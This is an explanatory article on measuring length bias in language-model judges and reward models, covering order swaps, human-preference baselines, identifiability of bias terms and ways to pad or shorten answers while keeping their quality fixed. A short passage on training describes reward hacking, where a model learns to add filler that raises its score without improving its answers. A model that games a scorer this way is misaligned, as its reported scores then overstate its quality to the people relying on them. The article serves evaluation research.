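# Controlled perturbation experiments for measuring length bias in language model judges

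## What is a language model judge, and what is length bias?

A language model judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) prompted to grade answers. It reads a question and one or more answers, usually written by other models, and returns a score or a choice. Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour or disfavour an answer because of its length rather than its quality. To measure it, researchers change an answer's length while holding its quality as steady as they can, and record how the judge's verdict changes. Such an edit, which changes one property of an answer and leaves the rest alone, is called a perturbation.

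Researchers use language models as judges because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not a travel blog post about Hawaii. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the wording an answer shares with a reference text, and two good blog posts may share very little. People can compare such posts, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore studied the use of strong language models in place of human graders, which they called "LLM-as-a-judge".

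The practice is now common enough to have official guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union. It says that automated grading offers scale and consistency, but that evaluators should check the output of judges, which it also calls "autograders", against human judgements on a representative sample.

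### What a judge reads and what it returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure in one line:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material to evaluate, $C$ is the surrounding context (mainly the instructions), $\oplus$ joins the two into one input, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation that the model $P_{\text{LLM}}$ generates from that input. The judge receives an answer's content, length, formatting and place in the prompt together as text, with no separate input for quality, so any of these features can affect the evaluation.

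Zheng and colleagues' prompt for comparing two answers is an example of $C$. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The question comes next, followed by the two answers, each with markers at its start and end. The judge must write a short explanation and finish with a letter in double square brackets, A or B for the better answer or C for a tie, so that a script can extract the verdict.

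That prompt also contains the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Their prompt for scoring a single answer omits this sentence, though it lists the same six qualities. A judge given the comparison prompt must therefore reward detail while ignoring length, even though adding detail makes a response longer.

Other researchers ask for the verdict in different forms. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) has the judge return a structured record containing its reasoning and a verdict of A, B or tie. In one of the templates that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the judge only has to choose the better of two summaries and doesn't need to give a reason.

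Zheng and colleagues give an example of a verdict that is hard to interpret. A user had asked two chatbots for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. One chatbot wrote three short, repetitive lines, and the other wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, criticized the short answer for repetition and called the long one "more helpful, relevant, and detailed". Most readers would agree. But GPT-4 also called the long answer accurate, even though that answer described the purchases as raising interest rates, which they tend to lower. GPT-4 may have got the economics wrong, or it may have missed the error because three full paragraphs looked authoritative, and one verdict is not enough to tell which.

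### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single answer. The researcher chooses the scale, and Gu and colleagues list ranges from 1–3 to 0–100. The prompt may also include a rubric, which describes what an answer must do to earn each score. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

Zheng and colleagues point out that both formats have drawbacks. Separate scores may not show a small difference that a direct comparison would, and they may shift when the researcher changes the judge model. With comparisons, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 20 chatbots make 190 pairs for every question.

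A tie is a verdict that neither answer is better. Some prompts allow a tie as a third option, and others force a choice. Gu and colleagues also describe a version with four options, which splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Whether ties are allowed matters when studying length bias. If a researcher builds two answers to be equally good, a tie is the correct verdict, and a judge that cannot declare one has to pick a side for some other reason. A single forced choice is therefore weak evidence, and only a lopsided count over many pairs suggests a preference.

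### Position bias and the order swap

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, for example because it comes first. It can be mistaken for length bias if a researcher always puts the longer answer first, because a judge that favours the first answer will then seem to favour longer answers.

The usual remedy is the order swap, in which the researcher shows the judge the same two answers twice, with their positions reversed the second time. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Reversing the order cannot change which answer is better, so a judge whose verdict changes with the order must be wrong at least once. The test needs no human labels. For a short and a long answer, the pairs of verdicts can be interpreted as follows.

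| Short answer shown first | Long answer shown first | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| picks the second | picks the first | prefers the longer answer in either place |
| picks the first | picks the second | prefers the shorter answer in either place |
| picks the first | picks the first | favours the first position |
| picks the second | picks the second | favours the second position |
| tie in one order only | a choice in the other | preference depends on the order |

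Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise call the result a tie. They also mention a method that needs fewer judgments: assigning positions at random so that the effect of order averages out over many pairs.

The order swap keeps a researcher from mistaking an effect of position for an effect of length, but it can still miss a length preference. A judge with a mild preference for long answers and a strong preference for the first position may pick the first answer every time, and its verdicts then won't show the length preference. Even if a judge consistently picks the longer answer, that doesn't prove a bias, since the longer answer may be better.

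Pointwise scoring avoids the usual form of this problem because the judge sees only one answer at a time. However, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) adds that a judge scoring with a rubric is in effect choosing from a list of score descriptions, and the order of that list might also affect the score.

### What counts as length bias

Definitions of length bias differ on whether it includes a preference for shorter answers. Zheng and colleagues, who call it verbosity bias, define it as a preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate than shorter ones. *BiasScope* (2026) defines it as a preference for longer or shorter text regardless of the quality of the content. The broader definition is more useful for measurement because a judge that marks down every long answer also uses length as a proxy for quality, and an experiment that tested only for a preference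 for longer answers would misdescribe that judge.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the idea a more exact form. Write $Q$ for the qualities of an answer that bear on the task and $Z$ for attributes that do not, such as tone, formatting or surplus words. An ideal judge's verdict would depend on $Q$ alone:

$$J = f(Q)$$

An actual judge's verdict may depend on both, and on irrelevant cues in the surrounding prompt:

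$$J = f(Q, Z, C)$$

By this definition, a judge is biased when changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically affect its verdict while $Q$ stays fixed. Length bias is bias caused by changes in length, which is part of $Z$.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from judgement error, where the judge gets $Q$ itself wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error that may be unrelated to the answer's length. The Federal Reserve verdict could be a case of bias or of judgement error. Determining which would require shortening the answer while keeping its mistake, then checking whether GPT-4 still accepts the mistake.

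The definition largely determines the experiment, which is to vary length while holding quality $Q$ fixed. But it obscures how hard it is to know that $Q$ stayed fixed.

### One question, three answers

Take the question "Why does ice float on water?" and three possible answers.

| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | Because ice is less dense than liquid water. | 8 |
| Elaborated | This comes down to density. Ice is less dense than liquid water, and it is precisely this lower density, relative to the liquid around it, that accounts for the fact that ice floats. | 33 |
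| Fuller | Because ice is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, its molecules lock into an open lattice with more empty space than the liquid has, so each gram takes up more room. | 33 |

A judge that prefers the longer answer may well be right, because that answer explains why ice is less dense than water, which many people who ask the question would want to know. Since the longer answer is also better here, the judge's preference alone is no reason to suspect length bias.

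A preference for the elaborated answer over the terse one is different. Both answers rest on the same fact, and the elaborated answer's other 25 words only restate it, so something other than information must explain the preference. It might be length itself, the impression of thoroughness from a word like "precisely", or the full sentences, which read more smoothly than a fragment. Gu and colleagues raise this concern about the usual method of rewriting an answer at greater length, because the rewrite may change the fluency or style even when it adds no information.

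The elaborated and the fuller answer have the same number of words, so a judge that scores only by word count would not favor either. A judge that can tell information from wording should prefer the fuller one. Experimenters use the same contrast on a larger scale. Soumik, for instance, tests judges on short answers against wordier versions of them, and on complete answers against versions with the end cut off. A judge that picks the longer text in both tests may be following length, at least in part, whereas one that picks the complete answer but does not favor the wordier one is responding to content.

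### Bias by what standard?

The preference for the elaborated answer may be justified. A child, or a reader new to the word "density", could find the longer version easier to follow, in which case the judge was right to prefer it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, make the general point that a preference for length can be spurious in one set of answers and legitimately track quality in another. Calling the preference a bias therefore requires a standard for what the verdict should have been, and researchers use two.

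The first is equal content by construction. The researcher makes both versions from the same facts and declares in advance that neither is better. Methods range from repeating sentences to adding fluent filler. The judge is then expected to call a tie, and consistently favouring the longer or the shorter version counts as bias. Soumik measures length bias this way. Xu and colleagues build their test answers on the same principle. Each answer is a set of short statements, and in the wordy version the statements have an added clause that sounds authoritative but gives no information.

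Expecting a judge to call a tie when two answers have the same content is a clear standard, and it needs no human graders. However, answers with the same content can differ in value to a reader. Extra words may help a beginner, but they take everyone longer to read, so a judge that slightly prefers the shorter answer is arguably judging well. Soumik allows for this, saying that a judge that attends to quality would either call a tie or weakly favour the original on such pairs. The expected tie is a sensible convention, but a small departure from it is weak evidence of a fault.

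The other standard is what people prefer on the same pair. By this standard, a judge is biased only to the extent that it rewards length more than human readers do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies this standard to scores by testing whether the model's score minus the average human score grows with the length of the text. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) applies it to choices by sorting the disagreements between the judge and people into two groups, those where people chose the concise answer and the judge chose the long one, and those where the reverse happened. Ordinary mistakes should fall into both groups, though not necessarily in equal numbers, so a large surplus in one group is a reason to suspect that length affected the judge's choices.

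Using human preference as the standard addresses the objection about beginners, because real readers decide whether the extra wording helped. But people are not neutral about length either. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which human evaluators rated longer summaries as better. If a judge favored padding exactly as much as people do, this measure would show no bias.

The two standards can therefore give different results for the same judge. Suppose a researcher builds a hundred pairs like the terse and the elaborated answer about ice, and both people and the judge prefer the elaborated version in 60 of them. The judge favours length 60 to 40 by the equal-content standard, but has no bias by the human-preference standard. If the judge had picked the elaborated version 90 times, it would be biased by both standards, though by different amounts. A reported bias is hard to interpret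 without knowing which standard was used.

### Why it matters

Organisations use judges to rank models. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, includes an evaluation of 220 knowledge-work tasks in which a panel of judges compares the results in pairs. The wins and losses determine each model's Elo rating, a type of rating also used for chess players. If a judge favours length, a developer can raise a model's ranking by making it wordier, and a model that answers briefly and correctly may rank lower.

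Developers also use judgements of quality in training, often through a reward model. A reward model learns from examples of preferred and rejected answers to give any new answer a numerical score. Developers use it mainly to train other models to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

Length bias does more harm in training than in ranking. A ranking applies the judge's bias once to existing answers, but training applies it repeatedly to a model that changes in response. If twenty words of filler raise the score, the model will tend to learn to write filler. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting a feature that the scorer overvalues, without improving its answers. Zhou and colleagues warn of this outcome when biased judges supply the training signal.

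## Why can length bias not be read off ordinary judgments?

In existing judgments, the longer answer may have won because it was better. Counting how often longer answers won is the easiest way to look for length bias, but the count mixes the effect of length with the effect of quality.

How often a judge picks the longer answer can even suggest the opposite of its actual bias. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the 419 answer pairs in LLMBar, where human annotators have marked the better answer in each pair. In the part called Neighbor, where the worse answers have a superficial appeal, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but the judge picked it in 40%, about three times as often as it should have. Taken alone, the 40% would suggest a mild preference for shorter answers. In another part, called Natural, the judge picked the longer answer in 55%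 of pairs, which would suggest a slight preference for length if the longer answer had not been better in 56% of them.

A count of how often the longer answer wins therefore has to be compared with how often it deserved to win, which is hard to measure when quality and length rise together. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. In 99.3% of the pairs, the longer document was also the one designed to be better. In a follow-up, lawyers compared the same excellent documents with weaker ones that the model had rewritten to be longer. Preference for the excellent documents fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

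If we assume for simplicity that the rewrite only reversed the effect of length, about two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage came from length. But Yang and colleagues say that even this does not separate length bias from quality, because the longer rewrites may contain more useful analysis.

The link between length and verdict can also change sign from one set of answers to another. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, reports correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 between two judges' preferences and the relative length of two models' answers. For a different model, which wrote the longer answer to 99% of the questions, the correlation was −0.14. The paper notes that 58 of its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. A judge that marks those answers down may be responding to faults that happen to come with length.

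### Using people as the yardstick

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) collected 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, all from the same small model, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers declined to call this a bias because the longer answers might have been more helpful.

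They then turned to HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired chatbot conversations with a human choice for each pair, and asked how often the judge disagreed with the human. Their measure is a difference between two rates of disagreement:

$$P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{human chose shorter}) - P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{human chose longer})$$

A positive value means that the judge errs more often when people preferred the shorter answer, as it would if it were biased towards longer answers. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, reports the same difference in terms of accuracy.

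This measure is better than counting wins because it at least takes into account what the verdict should have been. Saito and colleagues note that it records only which answer is longer, so it treats a gap of five words like a gap of five hundred. They recommend also plotting agreement against the size of the gap.

Errors in the human labels can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 80 of 100 pairs, people mislabel a fifth of the pairs at random, and the judge always picks the better answer. People then choose the longer answer in 68 pairs and the shorter in 32. The judge disagrees with 4 of the 68 and 16 of the 32, so it scores 0.44 despite having no length bias. HH-RLHF has a single human label for each pair, and its labellers favoured longer answers overall, so some of GPT-4's 0.328 could have arisen this way, but it is impossible to tell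 how much from the score.

### Asking one model for brief and detailed answers

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model to produce a win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the length of the answers by telling the answering model either to "Answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information.

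By definition, the baseline model scores 50% against its own standard answers. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. A developer could evidently raise a model's leaderboard rank by adding one sentence to the prompt.

The test doesn't isolate the judge's length bias, though, because the answering model wrote new answers each time, and their content changed along with their length. A model told to give more detail will usually add facts and examples that some readers would want, and one told to be concise may drop something useful. The swing from 22.9% to 64.3% therefore includes the judge's response to these changes in content.

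Dubois and colleagues also proposed correcting for length with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the baseline model's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

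That is good evidence that the correction makes a better leaderboard, but weaker evidence that the length term measures bias. The regression has a quality term for each model but not for each answer, so if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length term includes the effect of their higher quality.

Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left whole only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The edited set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected win rate of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length rather than missing content. Penalizing large length effects lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate.

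### Why more comparisons do not help

An obvious repair is to give every answer its own quality term and collect enough comparisons to estimate them all. Xu and colleagues prove that this cannot work, however many comparisons there are. They start from a standard model of a judge's choice between answer $a$, shown first, and answer $b$, shown second:

$$P(\text{judge picks } a) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

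Here $\theta$ is the quality of an answer, and $x$ is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one. The length coefficient $c$ is the weight the judge gives to elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its preference for the answer that comes first. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%.

If a judge with no position bias picks an elaborated answer A over a terse answer B 73% of the time, the quality and length-bias terms must total 1. Many combinations give that total, and the table lists three.

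| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | $c$ | Total | Judge picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers, biased judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 73% |
| A is better, unbiased judge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 73% |
| A is worse, very biased judge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 1 + 2 = 1 | 73% |

Comparisons with other answers do not settle the matter. Suppose there is a second elaborated answer, C, with a quality of 0.5 under the first explanation. Its total against B is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5. Its total against A is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, because both are elaborated and $c$ drops out. If C has a quality of 1.5 under the second explanation, its totals are the same: 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 against B and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 against A.

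The same trick works for any number of answers. Choose any number $d$, add $d$ times $x$ to the quality of every answer, and subtract $d$ from $c$. The total without the position term becomes

$$(\theta_a + d x_a) - (\theta_b + d x_b) + (c - d)(x_a - x_b) = \theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

and every predicted verdict stays the same. The comparisons can determine $\theta + cx$, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality, but they cannot divide it into real quality and bias. They can determine the position term $\kappa$, because a researcher can show the same two answers in both orders.

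The proof assumes that each answer has its own quality, which nothing else constrains. The AlpacaEval regression avoids the proof's conclusion only by assuming that the quality of individual answers can be left out. Statisticians and designers of psychological tests have long known versions of this mathematics, and Xu and colleagues do not present it as new. They object that people who correct language model judges report $c$ as if it could be determined from the data.

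Software will still return a value for $c$. The usual fitting method includes a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, which here favours values near zero. The prior determines which of the equally good fits is returned, and the effect is to count as bias whatever part of apparent quality goes along with elaboration. This is reasonable if elaborated answers are no better than terse ones on average, but if they are better, the correction removes real quality. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, correcting did more harm than good once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. It also did slight harm on two real datasets, SummEval and Nectar, where length correlated with quality.

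Independent information about quality removes the ambiguity. When Xu and colleagues used LLMBar's human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting, the judge's agreement with those labels rose from 58% to 86% on the Neighbor pairs and fell only slightly on the Natural pairs, from 94% to 93%. But this requires trusted labels, and the main reason for using a language model judge is to avoid collecting them.

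### Pairing two versions of the same content

The other solution is to change what the judge compares. Xu and colleagues write a terse and an elaborated version of each piece of content and give both the same quality term. When the judge compares the two versions of the same content, the quality terms cancel, leaving only $c$ and the position term.

The three explanations in the table lead to different predictions when the judge compares the elaborated answer A with a terse version of the same answer, again with no position bias. The judge should pick the elaborated version 50% of the time if $c$ is 0, 73% if $c$ is 1, and 88% if $c$ is 2.

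Showing both orders makes it possible to remove the effect of position. The total is $\kappa + c$ when the elaborated version comes first and $\kappa - c$ when the terse version does. Suppose the judge picks the elaborated version 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. These rates correspond to totals of 1.39 and −0.41, so $c$ is half their difference, about 0.9.

Xu and colleagues tested the design using four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as judges. Each content was a list of six statements about the Moon, some true and some false, and the elaborated version added an empty clause to each statement. The judges compared every pair of answers in a pool, in both orders. Xu and colleagues then analysed the same verdicts twice, first giving each version its own quality term and then making the two versions of a content share one.

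Xu and colleagues measured the evidence about $c$ in nats, a unit for comparing how well two explanations fit the same data. The difference in nats is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two explanations give to the observed verdicts. At 0 nats the two fit equally well, and at 1 nat one makes the verdicts about 2.7 times as probable as the other does. For each of several values of $c$, spread over a range two units wide, they readjusted all the other terms to get the best fit. The evidence that the verdicts provide about $c$ is the gap between the best and the worst of these fits.

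| Contents in the pool | Ordered comparisons | Evidence without pairing | Evidence with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

The proof guarantees the column of zeros, so it confirms the algebra but adds no information about the judges. The last column shows that even with 8 contents, the best value of $c$ makes the verdicts roughly 49,000 times as probable as the worst value in the range, and the evidence grows with the pool. Without pairing, even 26 times as many comparisons add no evidence.

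A strong prior on quality still pulls the estimate of $c$ towards zero, though a weak one has little effect. More importantly, the shared quality term is correct only if the added clauses leave quality unchanged. This is a much weaker assumption than one about how length relates to quality across all answers, and a researcher can check it by reading the edits. The resulting $c$ describes the judge's response to clauses of that kind, so adding words in a different way might give a different value. With that qualification, the method can compare judges, though Xu and colleagues applied it only to the four open-weight models. Their wider comparison of fifteen judges, in which the preference for elaboration varied widely, did not use pairing. Its values of $c$ therefore depend on the prior and show only how the judges differ under the same assumptions.

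### A near-zero correlation across 21 judges

The largest recent study of ordinary judgments seems to suggest that length bias has mostly gone away. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions with human verdicts on the answers. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length, $\text{len}(A) - \text{len}(B)$, and the verdict. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

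Norman and colleagues infer from this that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, and they advise evaluators to stop emphasizing it when they use standard prompts for comparing two answers. The study only weakly supports a decline, because its oldest judge dates from April 2024, which leaves no 2023 model for comparison.

The figures are also much lower than those in other studies. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 on news summaries for every judge they tested, including two that Norman and colleagues also tested, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b. The medical comparison in *MeditronFO* gave 0.13 and 0.14. The tasks and answers differ across these studies, so the results need not conflict, but a gap this wide needs an explanation.

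Taken at face value, the result would rule out that these judges simply pick the longer answer on MT-Bench, but it would not rule out length bias. The answers differ in quality as well as length, so a judge that favours length could still produce a correlation near zero if the longer answers were somewhat worse on average. The same correlation for the human verdicts would be a helpful comparison. If people tended to choose the longer answer in these pairs and the judges did not, the judges would be favouring brevity relative to people.

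The figures also provide no basis for ranking the judges. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02, which is twice the largest value in the study. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

The researchers used a single prompt for comparing answers and a single measure of length bias, and they switched off or restricted reasoning in models that normally reason before replying. They warn that other prompts, or leaving reasoning on, could change the results, and that the figure is not proof that length bias is solved.

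The paper describes its bias figures as estimates from order swaps, in which the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. Its measure of position bias only makes sense if the verdicts are recorded by position, as a win for the first or the second answer. The length figure then depends on whether the length difference is recalculated after the swap.

If a benchmark shows each pair of answers in both orders but the length difference is not recalculated after the swap, a judge that always picks the longer answer will get a correlation of zero over the whole benchmark. For example, suppose one answer has 300 words and the other 100. When the longer answer comes first, the difference (first minus second) is +200 and the first answer wins. After the swap, the second answer wins. If the difference is recalculated as −200, both verdicts count towards a positive correlation. If it stays at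 +200, the same difference is paired with one win for the first answer and one for the second, and the two verdicts cancel.

The paper does not specify which was done. The recalculation may well have been correct, in which case the low values are real for these judges and these answers. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict with the order in which the judge saw the answers, so anyone could then recompute the correlation for each order separately.

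## How can an answer's length be changed while its quality stays the same?

Pairing a short and a long version of the same answer isolates a judge's length bias only if both versions are equally good. Researchers' methods for changing the length range from edits a short script can make to full rewrites by a language model, and all of them change something besides length.

### Six edits to one answer

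The top row of the table shows a 21-word answer to a question about how to treat a minor burn. The other rows show the same answer after six kinds of edit, ordered roughly from the least altered to the most. Paraphrase has two rows because it can shorten or lengthen the answer.

| Edit | Result | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes. Take off any jewellery near it. Then cover it with cling film. | 21 |
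| Repeat a sentence | Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes. Take off any jewellery near it. Then cover it with cling film. | 30 |
| Restate the list | (The original, followed by:) In other words, hold it under the tap for 20 minutes, remove nearby rings or watches, and wrap it in cling film. | 43 |
| Add empty clauses | As is well established, cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes. It is also important to take off any jewellery near it. Then, as a final step, cover it with cling film. | 34 |
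| Expand redundantly | Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes. Running water is what cools the burn, so keep the burn under it for the full 20 minutes. Take off any jewellery near it, so that no jewellery is left near the burn. Then cover it with cling film, so that the burn is covered. | 54 |
| Paraphrase, verbose | The first thing to do is to hold the burn under running water for a period of 20 minutes. After that, you should take off any jewellery that is near it, and then you can cover it with cling film. | 40 |
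| Paraphrase, concise | Cool under running water 20 minutes, remove jewellery, cover with cling film. | 12 |
| Truncate | Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes. Take off any jewellery near it. | 15 |

Repeating a sentence lengthens an answer without introducing new words, so the facts and tone stay the same. However, it makes the answer less fluent, and a judge that marks it down for this may have good reason, since few people write this way. The position of the copy also matters, because repeating the sentence about cooling the burn at the end of this answer would look like an instruction to cool the burn again after covering it.

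Restating the list reads more naturally, but rewording can change the meaning. Here "cover" has become "wrap", and the usual first-aid advice is to lay cling film over a burn rather than wrap it round a limb that may swell. "Rings or watches" is also more specific than "jewellery", which some readers would find helpful. Restating a list and copying a sentence are both repetition padding, which lengthens an answer by repeating or restating what it already contains.

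Empty clauses leave the original sentences almost intact and add no facts about burns, but they change the tone. "As is well established" presents the advice as settled, and "it is also important" gives extra weight to the point about jewellery. A judge that prefers this version may be responding to its confident tone rather than its length. The clauses that Xu, Zeng and colleagues added to their statements about the Moon have the same weakness.

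A redundant expansion adds whole sentences that stay on the subject, so the padding is less obvious than a copied sentence. Here it makes the answer less clear, because the reader has to get through 54 words to find three steps. It also adds a little value, because "the full 20 minutes" might stop someone from giving up after five.

Paraphrase is the only one of these edits that can shorten a compact answer without dropping a step. But it changes every sentence, so small shifts in meaning are hard to avoid. In the verbose version, "after that" means the reader should leave the jewellery on until the cooling is over, and "you can cover it" turns an instruction into an option. The concise version omits "then", so the order of the last two steps is no longer explicit.

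*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer paraphrased to be both longer and shorter. The question asks where a man is if he lies on soft moss and looks up at the trees. The original answer chooses "forest" in 28 words, the longer version in 44 and the shorter one in 19, but the three differ in more than length. The shorter version drops "typically" from the original's claim that moss and trees are "typically found in a forest", which makes the claim stronger. The longer version begins "Looking carefully at the passage", which draws attention to the writer's care, and calls the forest "the most appropriate answer", which sounds less certain than the original's "the answer".

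Elaboration lengthens an answer with fluent explanatory wording that adds no new facts. It can involve adding clauses or redundant text, or paraphrasing at greater length.

Truncation removes the end of an answer and leaves the rest unchanged. The truncated burn answer doesn't mention covering the burn, so it is worse, and a judge should prefer the full one. Truncation is therefore most useful as a contrast to padding, as in Soumik's experiments. Cutting the last sentence of a maths solution may remove the result, while cutting a closing offer of further help takes away almost nothing of value. Cutting mid-sentence also makes an answer look broken, so a researcher who wants to test only the effect of missing content should cut between sentences.

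### What researchers tell the rewriting model to do

A script can copy a sentence, but expansions and paraphrases usually come from a language model, and the result depends heavily on the prompt.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models as judges on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. To test for length bias, they had another model lengthen the worse answer. They told it to add sentences and phrases that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant" and instructed it, "Do not introduce new information".

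*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on longer versions of correct solutions to school maths problems. The prompt for lengthening them reads, in part, "Add more explanation, detail each step thoroughly, and include additional context."

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used a third prompt in *RATE*, a paper on measuring what reward models respond to. They told GPT-4o to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. The table compares the three prompts with the editing rule from the moss example.

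| Source | What to add | What to keep | How much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Relevant but redundant sentences and phrases | The facts and the style | Not specified |
| Xu, Li and colleagues | A few explanatory or transitional phrases | The meaning | Slightly |
| Reber and colleagues | Not specified | Everything except length | Not specified |
| Fein and colleagues | Explanation, detail and context | The final answer | At least two to three times |

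A model given Jayarao and colleagues' prompt would write something like the redundant expansion above, whereas one given Fein and colleagues' prompt might explain that jewellery should come off because burnt skin swells, or that the water should be cool rather than icy. Many readers would want to know both of these things, so a judge's preference for the second model's longer answer over the short original would be poor evidence of length bias.

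Fein and colleagues instead compared a correct solution, either concise or verbose, with an incorrect one, and checked whether the reward model still scored the correct solution higher. This design holds correctness fixed and lets other qualities vary. If a reward model picks the correct solution more often when it is verbose, the added explanation may be the reason. But several newer reward models picked it less often, which better explanation can't account for. The remaining possibilities are that the models penalized length, or something that came with it, or that the rewrite introduced errors.

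Jayarao and colleagues lengthened the wrong answer instead, using only the part of RewardBench where answers are verifiable. Redundant sentences shouldn't make a wrong answer right, so a judge that switches to the lengthened answer has probably made a mistake. However, the rewriting model might correct the error while lengthening the answer.

A strict prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will change only an answer's length. When Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o answers that were phrased as questions, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it, so they had to add an instruction not to. When they asked it to shorten an answer about bombing hurricanes, it reorganised the answer under the words "Two key points", which changed the layout as well as the length.

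### Checking the edited answers

The simplest check is a word count, which shows how much the edit changed the length. The correct solutions that Fein and colleagues used averaged 171.1 words before lengthening and 477.3 after, or 2.8 times as many. The incorrect solutions averaged 183.9 words, close to the length of the concise correct ones. An average can hide individual failures, such as an answer that came back almost unchanged, so a researcher should also check the count for each pair.

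Checking that the facts survived the edit is harder. If the edit only added text, a script can delete the additions and confirm that the original remains. A rewrite requires comparing the meaning of the two versions, though for maths problems a script can at least compare the final results. Fein and colleagues had a model attempt each problem 100 times and verified that a solution was correct before having it lengthened. That check can't catch arithmetic errors introduced by the lengthening, so the lengthened version needs its own check.

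For open-ended answers, a researcher can list the facts in the original and have a person or another model check that each one appears in the edited version. Checking the edited version for new facts is just as important, because a model told to lengthen an answer tends to add some. If a language model does the checking, it may have the same length bias as the judge being tested.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, describe a check suited to experiments that edit the worse answer in a pair. They rewrite that answer to include a feature that a reward model seems to overvalue. They then discard the rewrite if it lacks the feature or if the other answer is no longer clearly better.

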